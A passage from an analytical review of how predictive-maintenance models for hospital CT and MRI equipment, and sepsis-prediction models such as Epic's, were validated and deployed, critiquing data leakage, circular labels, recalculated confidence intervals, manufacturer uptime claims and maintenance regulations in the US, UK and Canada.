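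The test also did not follow chronological order. Tube 6 ran from March 2017 to July 2018, before any of the others started, so the model predicted its life after training entirely on later tubes. Training only on tubes that had already failed would have left very little data. The model could have trained on tubes 4 and 6 to predict the life of tube 5, but only on tube 6 for each of the other four later tubes.

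Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data from a single hospital cannot support claims about other institutions or other types of scanner. If the preprocessing was sound, their results support the narrower conclusion that a model can transfer between tubes at the same hospital, and that some models transfer much better than others.

### MRI coils: learning the fault or the location

An older study, *Prediction of MRI Hardware Failures based on Image Features using Time Series* (Kuhnert, Pflüger and Maier, 2020), covered many more devices. It used signal and noise measurements from head-and-neck coils on 238 Siemens MRI scanners of one type. These coils receive the radio signals from which the scanner builds an image. Of the 29,878 sequences of measurements, 2.2% came from defective coils. The researchers held out several coils at a time, so no coil appeared in both training and test data.

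The best model had 98.33% accuracy, barely above the 97.8% from classifying every coil as normal. The study also reports 90% precision and 84% recall, averaged over ten rounds of testing. The labels separate normal coils from broken ones, so these figures measure how well the model recognised damage, not how many days of warning it would give.

The model also had an average false-positive rate of 1.33%. Applied to all 29,878 sequences, these rates would give about 553 correct alarms and 389 false ones, a precision of 59%. The reported precision may be higher because it was averaged over rounds. If most false alarms occurred in one or two rounds, precision would be very low in those rounds but near 100% in the others. That pattern would suggest that a few healthy coils behaved unusually, and a hospital that owned one of them would get far more false alarms than average.

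A larger concern is that some of the data came from Siemens research halls, where staff measured defective coils specifically to represent various hardware failures. The halls may have differed from hospitals in their electrical noise or in what lay inside the scanner during the measurement. A model could then learn to classify a coil as defective from signs that the measurement was taken in a research hall.

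A companion paper, *Prediction of MRI Hardware Failures based on Image Features using Ensemble Learning* (Kuhnert, Pflüger and Maier, 2020), states that the halls supplied measurements of both normal and broken coils. This reduces the risk but does not remove it. For example, if the halls supplied 80% of the defective sequences but only 0.2% of the normal ones, a model that recognised only the location would have 80% recall and 90% precision, close to the published results. Neither paper gives the real proportions, which may be quite different, or reports results by location.

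Holding out coils would not expose this shortcut, since coils from the halls could still appear in both sets. Three other tests would:

- train and test the model only on coils from hospitals;
- check whether it can separate normal from broken coils within the halls;
- train a second model to guess the location of normal coils from the same measurements.

If the second model could not tell the locations apart, the shortcut would be unlikely. If it could, the published accuracy would need re-examination.

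The companion paper reports a higher accuracy, 99.09%, from combining two neural networks, each tested on coils it had not trained on. To merge the networks' predictions, Kuhnert and colleagues fitted a model to half of the results and tested it on the other half. They do not say whether they kept each coil's results in the same half, so leakage may account for part of the improvement from this step.

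### Fifteen Malaysian facilities

Abd Rahman, Mohamad Zaki and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting medical device failure*, analysed 8,294 devices of 44 types, from infusion pumps to CT scanners, at 15 government facilities in Perak. The model assigned each device to one of three classes: no recorded failure, a first failure within three years of purchase, or a first failure after more than three years. The best version classified 79.5% of devices correctly. Including 15 facilities does not by itself make the study an external validation.

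The study used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, with no facility held out. It therefore tested the model on other devices in hospitals already represented in the training data. The hospital's code was one of the 17 original inputs but not one of the eight in the final model. The existing data cover 15 facilities, so the researchers could train on 14, test on the remaining one and repeat this for each facility.

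A more serious weakness is that the inputs include the total time a device has been out of order and the total cost of its repairs. Both are zero for every device that has never failed and grow only after a failure, so they partly reveal the class that the model is meant to predict. If every failed device had some recorded downtime, a simple rule that puts devices with no downtime in the first class and all others in the second would be right for 6,338 of the 8,294 devices, or 76.4%. The published model, with its eight inputs, was only three percentage points better.

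A buyer choosing a new ventilator would not know its future downtime or repair costs, so the model could not achieve the reported accuracy at the time of purchase, when a prediction of first failure would be most useful. A device bought in early 2021 that had not failed by April 2021 also counted as failure-free, although it had barely been used. Survival analysis would treat such a record as incomplete.

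The study's only measure of usage was a code for either 12 hours a day, six days a week, or 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Staff assigned the code based on the typical pattern for each location, because the devices had no usage sensors. The code had almost no effect on the predictions, and the final model did not include it. This is weak evidence that heavy use is harmless, since two infusion pumps with the same code could have run for very different numbers of hours.

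Abd Rahman and colleagues estimate that maintaining two of the classes less often would save about 326,000 ringgit a year. Their data cannot support this estimate either. The model predicts failures only under the present schedule, and some devices may have avoided failure because technicians serviced them twice a year.

### Log events and power consumption

Pajaziti and Statovci used a temporal split, which is rare in studies of scanners. They trained two models on the first 80% of their records from a CT scanner in Kosovo and tested them on the last 20%. Both had an accuracy of 97.3%.

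The split was appropriate, but the labels came from statistical rules instead of real failures. The rules used the number of events, the share of severe events, sudden bursts of activity and the tilt of the scanner's frame. The models received much of the same information as inputs, so they could score well by reconstructing the rules. The team also created the labels before dividing the data. If they used the whole period to calculate what counted as unusual, the test months influenced the training labels.

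The same circularity affects the paper's conclusion that heavy use makes the scanner less stable. A busy scanner logs more events, and a high event count is part of the definition of an anomaly, so some increase in anomalies during busy periods was inevitable. The monthly figures for severe events do not show a simple link with workload. The scanner logged about 0.5 severe events per scan in July 2025, the busiest month, and three per scan in October 2025, when the records cover only 236 scans.

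A support vector machine and a neural network had the same overall accuracy, but the support vector machine's errors grew during the busiest periods, while the neural network's stayed more even. Researchers would miss this difference in robustness if they reported only one figure for the whole test period. It is unknown whether the difference would also appear in predictions of real breakdowns.

Lin and Ji (2024), in *An Efficient Prediction Model on the Operation Quality of Medical Equipment*, recorded more about the surroundings than any of the other scanner studies. Their inputs included room temperature, humidity, cleanliness, frequency of use and maintenance. The data came from MRI and CT equipment at one hospital in East China, with readings every ten minutes during the working day for 213 days. But the model predicts active power (the electricity a machine actually consumes), not failures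 or disturbances in the supply such as voltage sags.

Lin and Ji divided the data 70:30 and then compared forecasts for a day or two in early January 2024. R-squared was 0.95 for MRI and 0.96 for CT, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 for an LSTM. These figures support short-term forecasts at the same hospital in winter. The training data began in June and so included summer conditions, but the January forecasts could not show how well the model performs in summer. They acknowledge that they had no external dataset.

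Their data cleaning would also be risky in a failure-prediction model. They replaced readings more than three standard deviations from the mean with estimates from similar records. This removes many sensor errors, but it could also remove a power surge that is the first sign of a fault. A developer using power consumption to predict breakdowns would need to keep these readings, mark them as unusual and compare them with repair records.

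### A validation protocol for devices, sites, periods and usage

Together, these studies tested models on new tubes, new coils and a later period, but none separated the effects of device, site, time and workload. A better protocol would change one of these at a time and then change them together. Platte and colleagues propose a similar series of tests for new phones, new people and later recordings. The table adapts their series to a group of hospitals with several CT scanners each.

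| Test | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Random days from all scanners | The remaining days |
| Period | An earlier year | A later year on the same scanners |
| Device | All scanners but one at each hospital | The remaining scanner at each hospital |
| Usage | Weeks of light and moderate use | The busiest weeks on the same scanners |
| Site | All hospitals but one | The remaining hospital |
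| Combined | Earlier years at all hospitals but one | A later year at the remaining hospital, with results for each level of use |

The reference test gives an optimistic upper limit. Platte and colleagues always report it together with the overlap between windows and never use it to decide whether a model is ready. The drop from the reference test to each of the next four tests roughly measures the harm from one kind of change, provided the training sets are similar in size. The combined test is closest to what happens when a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere.

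A split by date needs a gap between the training and test periods. If a model uses the last *L* days of readings to predict failure in the next *h* days, the label for the final training day depends on the *h* days after it, and the first test prediction uses *L* days of readings. Researchers should therefore leave out at least *L* + *h* − 1 days between the periods to prevent overlap. For a five-day window and a seven-day prediction, that is 11 days. Each test period should also cover a full year where possible, to include both summer heat and dry winter air.

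Researchers should measure usage directly, such as by exposures, scan seconds or energy per week, and give missing data its own code. They should compare busy and quiet weeks on the same scanner. Otherwise, the busiest weeks might all come from one machine, and the test would compare devices instead of levels of usage. Platte and colleagues had a similar problem in their second mine, where each person carried the same phones throughout, so the effects of a new phone and a new person were hard to separate. The effects of device and site are just as hard to separate if every hospital in a study has only one scanner.

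Developers should use only the training data to make any choice that depends on the data, including how to rescale it, which inputs to select, how to fill in missing values, how to duplicate examples of rare failures and where to set the alarm threshold. To compare versions of a model, they should hold out devices or hospitals within the training data. They should not use the final test data until they have settled on one version.

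The results should include recall, precision and false alarms per scanner per month for every device and hospital, with the worst result as well as the average. They should also be compared with simple strategies, such as never raising an alarm, always predicting 30 days, or replacing each tube at a fixed age. Training the final version several times would show whether its performance depends on luck. Platte and colleagues trained location models repeatedly and found that one had a good average, but its weakest 5% of runs were worse than guessing. They therefore set a minimum for the weak runs, and a hospital could set a similar minimum for recall before it sees the results.

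The number of failures will limit what any of these tests can establish. If a model detects five of six tube failures, its recall is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. To estimate a recall of 80% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 61 independent failures in each test they want to interpret separately. A hospital with a few scanners would take decades to collect that many. Manufacturers and large maintenance companies already receive data from many hospitals, so they are best placed to run the full protocol. A single hospital could still run the period test and publish its results for each tube, so that others could pool them with results from other hospitals.

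## Maintenance models in live use

A model that does well on old records may still make no difference in live use. Technicians have to receive its alerts, believe them, and have the time and parts to respond. The benefit also depends on what would have happened without the model. Few hospitals have measured this benefit, and Alkhatib, Katmah and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision Support Framework for Preventing Medical Equipment Failure*, call the use of predictive maintenance in healthcare "fragmented". A hospital in Wenzhou, China, measured it by using models to set maintenance priorities on one campus during 2025 and comparing the results with those of a second campus that kept its usual schedules.

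### The Wenzhou deployment

Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven priority assessment and deployment framework for medical equipment maintenance*, describe two models that rated each device as low, medium or high urgency, one for preventive maintenance and the other for repairs after a failure. The team trained the preventive model on 2024 records covering 8,967 devices and the repair model on 2024 records covering 957.

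From 2 January to 25 December 2025, the preventive model rated 830 devices on the Longwan campus and recommended how often and how promptly to service them. The Lucheng campus, with 849 devices, kept manual scheduling. About 70% of the devices on each campus were patient monitors. The rest were ventilators, anaesthesia machines, infant incubators, dialysis machines and ultrasound scanners. Engineers accepted 816 of the 830 preventive recommendations and followed the repair model for all 68 devices that failed.

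Neither model used sensor readings. The inputs came from the hospital's equipment records and included a device's age, function, past failures, downtime, missed services and repair costs, and whether a backup was available. None measured heat, power quality or hours of use. Heat in a ward would change the inputs for a ventilator only after the ventilator had begun to break down more often. The deployment is therefore evidence about maintenance planning in a real hospital, but it hardly tests robustness to changes in environment, usage or sensors.

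### What the 94% accuracy measured

On devices held back from training, the preventive model had an accuracy of 93.8% and the repair model 86.5%. These figures measure how often the models matched labels from a clustering algorithm, because the team had no independent record of which devices were urgent. The team used k-means clustering to divide the devices into three groups, assigning each device to the group whose average features were closest to its own. It named the groups low, medium and high urgency, then trained the models to predict each device's group from the same features used to form the groups.

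Anyone who knew the positions of the three cluster centres could calculate every device's group exactly, without machine learning. The preventive model matched that calculation for about 15 devices in 16. Its accuracy does not measure how many of the "urgent" devices would later fail, and the rule-based labels of Pajaziti and Statovci have the same problem. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their models predict cluster membership, not independently confirmed urgency.

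The groups also partly reflect the type of device. In the 2024 preventive data, 87% of monitors were in the medium group. Because the Longwan campus had so many monitors, 77% of its devices were in that group, compared with 37% of devices in the training data. An engineer choosing which monitor to service first gets little help from a rating that most monitors share.

The hospital could test at little cost whether the preventive model predicts failures. It could rate the Lucheng devices at the start of a year, hide the ratings from the engineers, and count the failures in each group at the end. If the engineers saw the ratings, they might prevent some of the failures that the test needs to count.

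### Recalculating the difference in failures

During the deployment, 8.2% of devices on the model campus failed, compared with 8.9% on the other. Ye and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.57 to −0.03 percentage points, which would just exclude chance as an explanation. The published counts do not support such a narrow interval. If the failure rates on the two campuses are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the numbers of devices are *n*₁ and *n*₂, the standard 95% interval is

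(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

This gives an interval of −3.4 to +1.9 points, so the data are compatible with a useful reduction, no effect or a modest increase. An interval as narrow as the published one would require about 12 times as many devices. The table shows the results of the same formula for the other counts.

| Outcome | Model campus | Comparison campus | Published interval (points) | Recalculated interval (points) |
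|---|---|---|---|---|
| All devices with failures | 68 of 830 | 76 of 849 | −1.57 to −0.03 | −3.4 to +1.9 |
| Monitors | 46 of 585 | 47 of 596 | −1.24 to +1.25 | −3.1 to +3.0 |
| Ultrasound scanners | 5 of 66 | 2 of 77 | +0.52 to +9.28 | −2.3 to +12.3 |
| Dialysis machines | 5 of 35 | 12 of 44 | −23.17 to −2.43 | −30.5 to +4.6 |
| Life-support devices | 12 of 144 | 15 of 132 | −5.88 to −0.11 | −10.1 to +4.0 |
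| Repeat failures among failed devices | 8 of 68 | 15 of 76 | −13.62 to −2.18 | −19.8 to +3.8 |

Every recalculated interval includes zero. The formula is only approximate for the smallest groups, but a more exact method would not make five failures against two convincing. Monitors failed equally often on both campuses, and ultrasound scanners failed more often on the model campus, although the paper describes the trend as favourable for all four types of equipment. The model campus had eight fewer failed devices in total, and dialysis machines account for seven of the eight.

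The model may still have been useful. A study with about 840 devices in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 9% to about 5.4%, but it would often miss a smaller improvement that a hospital might value.

### Unplanned maintenance and cost

The other two headline results look stronger. Unplanned maintenance was 4.2% on the model campus and 8.7% on the comparison campus, but the paper does not say what these are percentages of. They cannot be shares of devices, because 4.2% of the model campus's 830 devices is 35, and 68 failed and needed repair. They may be shares of all maintenance jobs. If each failed device was repaired once, the model campus would have had about 1,620 jobs and the comparison campus about 870. The two campuses would then have had almost the same number of breakdowns, and the model campus's unplanned share would be about half as large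 mainly because it did far more scheduled work.

Maintenance cost 4.8% of equipment value at Longwan, the campus that used the model, and 7.3% at the other campus, and was lower at Longwan for all four types of equipment. For monitors, it cost 3.2% and 5.1%. Monitors failed at the same rate on both campuses, so fewer breakdowns cannot explain that difference, but cheaper repairs or different service contracts could. Ye and colleagues compared several characteristics of the campuses before the deployment, but not maintenance cost, so Longwan may already have been cheaper to maintain. They also leave the cost of building and running the system to future research.

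### What a two-campus comparison can attribute to the model

The comparison campus, Lucheng, was still useful because the recorded failure rate also fell there, although nobody used the model. In the baseline records, about 48% of devices on each campus had failed at least once, compared with 8–9% during the deployment. The baseline may cover a longer period or count failures differently. Without Lucheng, a simple before-and-after study could have credited the model with this large drop.

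The campuses were similar in equipment age, device types and past failures, which makes a large initial difference in reliability less likely. But each campus has its own building, managers, technicians and reporting habits. If Longwan hired two good engineers in 2025, or its nurses stopped reporting minor faults, the change would affect all 830 devices at once. The confidence intervals above treat devices as independent, so they don't account for campus-wide effects. Including more devices would not solve this, because the study has only one campus on each side of the comparison.

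Supervision also became closer when the model was introduced. Engineers on the Longwan campus recorded whether they followed each recommendation and finished the work on time. They completed 98–100% of planned maintenance, whereas before the deployment 41% of the devices there had missed at least one scheduled service. Finishing the scheduled work may have helped more than the urgency ratings did, but Ye and colleagues give no completion rate for the comparison campus. They report that the benefits were associated with the model and do not claim that it caused them.

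A stronger trial could introduce the model at all four of the hospital's campuses, one at a time in random order. To separate the effect of the ratings from that of the supervision, the hospital could track work equally closely everywhere but have some wards rank devices by a simple rule, such as oldest first.

### Manufacturers' uptime figures

Manufacturers have far more predictive systems in service than hospitals do, but most published results are the companies' own statements in marketing material. The main examples are *Beyond Downtime* (on MRI scanners) and a page on CT tubes from GE HealthCare, *Remote Services* and a 2023 article from Philips, and *TubeGuard* from Siemens Healthineers.

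| Company statement | Method | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| GE HealthCare, MRI: about 2.5 more days of uptime a year and up to 60% less unplanned downtime | 34 pilot systems compared with 228 on break-and-fix service for six months | All hours of the year |
| GE HealthCare, CT tubes: up to 75% less downtime | Calculation from 88 systems with tube failures and labour times for 138 events | All hours, for the failures |
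| Philips, MRI: about 35% of cases detected proactively | Count for August 2023 to July 2024, with no comparison group | Cases from connected systems under contract |
| Philips: 35% of MRI, 20% of image-guided therapy and 17% of CT cases "solved predictively" | Not given | Maintenance cases, not defined further |
| Siemens Healthineers: prevents tube failures | Not given | No figure |

The GE HealthCare figures for MRI come closest to a controlled comparison. The company used the service on about 1,500 scanners but measured its effect on the 34 pilot systems, and does not explain how it chose them. It also doubled six months of results to represent a year, although heat and workload can change with the seasons. The comparison group had break-and-fix service, so the study does not show what prediction adds to a good preventive contract.

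The size of the benefit also depends on how much downtime a hospital already has. Counting 24 hours a day, 2.5 days is 60 hours, which is more than the 50 hours of unplanned downtime that CADTH reports for an average Canadian unit in a year. The two sources may count hours differently. If all hours count, a scanner that fails on Friday evening and is back on Monday morning is down for more than 60 hours, even if no patients were booked that weekend.

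For CT tubes, the 75% figure is the reduction in downtime when a correct alert lets the hospital plan a replacement, which takes 12–16 hours, instead of losing two to three days to a failure. The average reduction must be lower because models miss some failures and raise false alarms. Suppose ten tubes are about to fail, each failure causes 60 hours of downtime, and each planned replacement causes 14. Without a model, the hospital loses 600 hours. A perfect model would reduce this to 140, a 77% reduction. A model that caught eight of the ten failures but also caused eight unnecessary replacements would leave 344 hours of downtime, a 43% reduction, and the hospital would have bought eight extra tubes.

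Philips' 35% resembles recall, because it is the share of cases that the company detected proactively. But a case need not be a breakdown, and the figure does not show how many alerts were false. *AI for Service Innovation of Medical Imaging Systems* (Gao, 2025) describes a Philips database with live data from its connected equipment, three to nine years of history and records from repair shops. With these data, Philips could probably report recall, false alarms and warning time for each type of scanner, and compare hot months with cool ones.

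A company can meet an uptime guarantee through faster repairs, without predicting any failures. Philips offers guarantees of up to 98%, depending on the contract, which would allow about seven days of downtime a year if the guarantee covers every hour. The trade journalist Matt Skoufalos quotes a Siemens manager who said that a 95% guarantee could allow 10 to 12 days of downtime a year. Five per cent of a calendar year is 18 days, so the manager was probably counting working days.

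### Spare parts and replacement decisions

Some of the benefit that companies credit to prediction may come from having a spare part ready. At the US hospital that uses GE HealthCare's Tube Watch service, replacing a tube used to take up to three days because of delivery times. The hospital now also keeps a spare tube on site, which would shorten the delay even after an unpredicted failure.

*Linear accelerator (linac) downtime analysis assisted with a Large Language Model (LLM)*, a 2025 study of radiotherapy machines, describes a hospital that used its own failure history to decide which spare parts to stock. Multi-leaf collimators, which shape the beam with moving metal leaves, failed often, so the department stocked nearly every part for them. It avoided treatment delays when suppliers ran short during the pandemic. This approach requires knowing which parts fail often, but not when the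 next one will fail, and sensor drift does not make a spare less useful. It suits parts that a hospital can afford to keep in stock until they are needed.

The same study shows why before-and-after comparisons of maintenance are difficult. Downtime rose on the department's oldest machine in recent years, probably because of its age. A predictive system might have looked harmful if introduced at that point, or excellent if introduced with new machines.

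*Risk or Replace* (2026) uses predictions to calculate when to replace the X-ray tubes in systems that guide surgical procedures, weighing the risk of failure against the useful life lost by replacing a tube early. It tests its replacement thresholds on recorded wear from real tubes, so it does not show what happens when a hospital follows them.

### How US rules limit action on predictions

Even a reliable prediction may not allow a hospital to change its maintenance schedule. US hospitals in the Medicare programme must meet conditions set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), whose current guidance is in *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026). A hospital complies if it follows the manufacturer's maintenance activities and schedule, and it may service equipment more often than recommended.

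To service a device less often or in a different way, a hospital needs an alternate equipment management programme. Qualified staff must assess the risk to patients and staff, considering how the hospital uses the device, what would happen if it failed, whether a backup is available and how often similar devices have failed. The hospital must document its reasons, record failures and check that performance has not declined, including through faults that users may not notice, such as lost calibration.

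CMS names predictive maintenance as an acceptable strategy. In its example, a hospital replaces a battery a year later than the manufacturer recommends because monitoring has shown that the battery keeps enough capacity. In another example, a hospital replaces the battery of an ambulance defibrillator more often than the battery of an identical defibrillator at a nursing station, because the ambulance crew uses the device more and charges it from an unstable power supply. A predictive model could support either decision. However, CMS expects hospitals to follow their written alternate programme strictly, so a hospital whose model changed the schedule every week would probably need to document the decision rule in advance.

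Hospitals must follow the manufacturer's maintenance schedule for imaging and radiologic equipment, medical lasers, and new equipment that does not yet have enough maintenance history to judge the risk of changing the schedule. Most of the devices in the Wenzhou study would therefore be eligible for a different schedule in the United States, but a CT scanner would not.

After an alert about a CT scanner, a hospital can add an inspection or replace a tube early, but it is not allowed to cancel a recommended service just because a model rates the scanner as low risk. The model can therefore save money by preventing breakdowns but not by reducing scheduled service, and each false alarm adds work. Manufacturers have more freedom because they can base their own recommendations on monitoring of the equipment's condition.

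The exclusion of imaging equipment goes back at least to CMS's *Hospital Equipment Maintenance Requirements* (2013). Radiology Business' *CMS Updates Imaging Equipment Maintenance Standards for Hospitals* reports that the manufacturers' trade association welcomed that guidance, and that five members of Congress had raised concerns about the effect of looser rules on patient safety. In the trade publication DOTmed, a hospital equipment specialist named Waninger took the opposite view, arguing that a risk-based programme would include any maintenance that the evidence supported. She also knew of technicians who could not carry out the recommended procedure because the manufacturer had changed the equipment without updating the instructions. Both sides have a financial interest, since the rule affects who controls the maintenance of expensive scanners.

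Under the US guidance, hospitals must document equipment failures in an alternate programme, but the maintenance record does not have to include failures caused by operator error. If a hospital kept only the required maintenance records, a model trained on them would have few examples of damage from misuse.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK approach was broadly similar when Sezdi described it in 2016. The regulator advised hospitals to follow either the manufacturer's recommendations or an alternative programme based on valid standards of practice. Contracts can restrict a hospital as much as regulations do. At the Turkish hospital in the same study, the maintenance company had to visit every month because the hospital paid the annual fee in twelve instalments, so the visits would have gone ahead even if a model had predicted that a machine was healthy.

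In Canada, too, service contracts usually fix the dates of maintenance visits. CADTH advises hospitals to settle in the contract who owns the data and who is liable, because the equipment maker, software developer, cloud provider or hospital could be responsible for a wrong prediction. Some predictive tools work only on the vendor's own machines. About 40% of Canadian CT and MRI units were more than ten years old, and older units may need extra sensors before a model can monitor them. CADTH also warns that remote monitoring may discourage technicians from inspecting equipment in person, which is often how they find a loose thermocouple or a blocked filter.

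## Patient-deterioration models in live use

The best-documented patient-deterioration model in live use is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health record company Epic Systems. According to company figures for August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and includes 7,401 cases of sepsis in its own study.

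### What carries over to equipment

Both kinds of model depend on sensors that staff attach and records that staff create, so they can make some of the same mistakes. An alarm threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another, and an entry in the record may show only that somebody already suspects a problem.

The loss of accuracy measured in a sepsis model cannot be used to estimate the loss in a model that predicts CT tube failure, because patients deteriorate and machines fail by different mechanisms. Sepsis can develop within hours, whereas a CT tube wears out over months or years.

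Sepsis also has several competing definitions, whereas a tube that no longer produces X-rays has clearly failed. Most of the recent studies use Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and a worsening of organ function at about the same time. Researchers infer the suspicion from orders for cultures (laboratory tests for microbes) and antibiotics, so the label depends partly on a doctor's decision. The Košice team's label also depended on a decision, because the team counted a CT tube as faulty if the hospital replaced it.

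### The original sepsis model at a new hospital

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the original sepsis model. Researchers in Michigan obtained 0.63 when they validated it externally on almost 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

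The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop, because the two evaluations also measured different outcomes. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. A hospital that checked a manufacturer's tube model could face the same problem if the manufacturer counted replaced tubes and the hospital counted arcs.

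A later comparison used the same model at nine hospitals and covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. Something similar could happen in a hospital with old scanners, where many tubes run hot and log errors but are not about to fail.

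### Sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported receiving too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared alert counts at 24 hospitals in four health systems between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

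| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. This alone would raise the share of patients with an alert. If none of the missing patients would have triggered one, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. Cancellations could therefore explain at most about 5 points of the 11-point rise in the share (from 9.4% to 20.5%), and they cannot explain the 43% rise in the total number of alerts.

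The rest of the increase could mean that more patients were dangerously ill, that the model mistook COVID-19 for bacterial sepsis, or both. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the episode is evidence that workload rose, but not that the model got worse. They also note that even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis. The increase was larger and more consistent at big hospitals than at small ones.

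The closest parallel for equipment is a change in the mix of work. If a hospital sent its simple scans elsewhere and kept the long ones, the share of scanner-days with an alert would rise even if the model was working normally.

### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four US health systems that had each tuned it first, using scores it produced live for 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. The original model, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new one did better at every site.

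To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score needed for 60% recall | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare (Georgia) | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

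The required score ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of cases. A hospital that buys a tube model will probably need to set its own threshold too.

Part of the difference in AUROC comes from how long patients stayed. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and the median patient received 93 scores at Michigan but 11 at MetroHealth, where most people went home within hours. Each extra score is another chance for a healthy patient to cross the threshold. Similarly, if a model scored scanners every few minutes while they ran and the hospital counted any high score as an alarm, a scanner that runs day and night would be more likely to trigger a false alarm than one that runs eight hours a day.

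The table gives precision per encounter. If each prediction is counted separately, with 12 hours allowed for sepsis to appear, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

The model also depends on how quickly a hospital can do a blood count. The study followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, because these scores vary too much. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If the excluded patients count as missed, recall falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A slower laboratory would be enough to lower recall in this way, without any change in the patients.

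Showing alerts to doctors also complicates testing a model. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert can raise its own chance of being counted as correct. The opposite happens with CT tubes, where a successful alert leads to an early replacement and then looks false. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider the effect limited in their study, since sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

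### Running the model silently

A hospital can avoid this bias by recording the scores without showing them to anyone. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals from March to August 2024. They trained the revised model on about 250,000 local encounters from January to May 2023 and tested it on 198,494 new ones.

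The AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The model, patients and scores were identical, so the differences came entirely from how sepsis was defined. Any comparison between hospitals that define the outcome differently could show a gap this large even if the environment and sensors had no effect.

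Easy cases also raise the overall figure. About 68% of the patients visited the emergency department and went home, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. A test that mixed nearly new CT tubes with very old ones could similarly overstate how well a model predicts tube failure, since telling new tubes from old ones is easier than finding the old tube that will fail next.

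Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in weekly performance. Their study lasted less than six months and included no winter, so it provides little evidence about seasonal change.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also ran the revised model silently, at three hospitals in the Boston area, but without local tuning. They analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. The usual method takes each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. The second method checks each hour's prediction against whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUROC dropped to 0.62 and the precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

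Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates a model's performance because it uses the time sepsis began, which a nurse on the ward would not know, to select a septic patient's score, and discards that patient's earlier false alerts. The hourly method also has drawbacks, since its results depend on the chosen time windows. Wong, Currey and colleagues obtained 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over 12 hours, but they used tuned models and a different calculation, so the gap cannot be attributed to tuning alone.

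When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis often triggered an early false alert, and the muting then suppressed the correct one. Maintenance software that mutes a scanner's alarm for a week after a technician finds nothing wrong would carry the same risk, particularly for intermittent faults.

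### How other sepsis models vary

The performance of sepsis models other than Epic's also varies between hospitals. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies, most of them retrospective, and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.913 (95% confidence interval 0.887 to 0.933). The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, but a hospital considering a model needs the prediction interval, which estimates where the AUROC would fall in a new setting. The prediction interval ran from 0.660, which is barely useful, to 0.983, which is nearly perfect.

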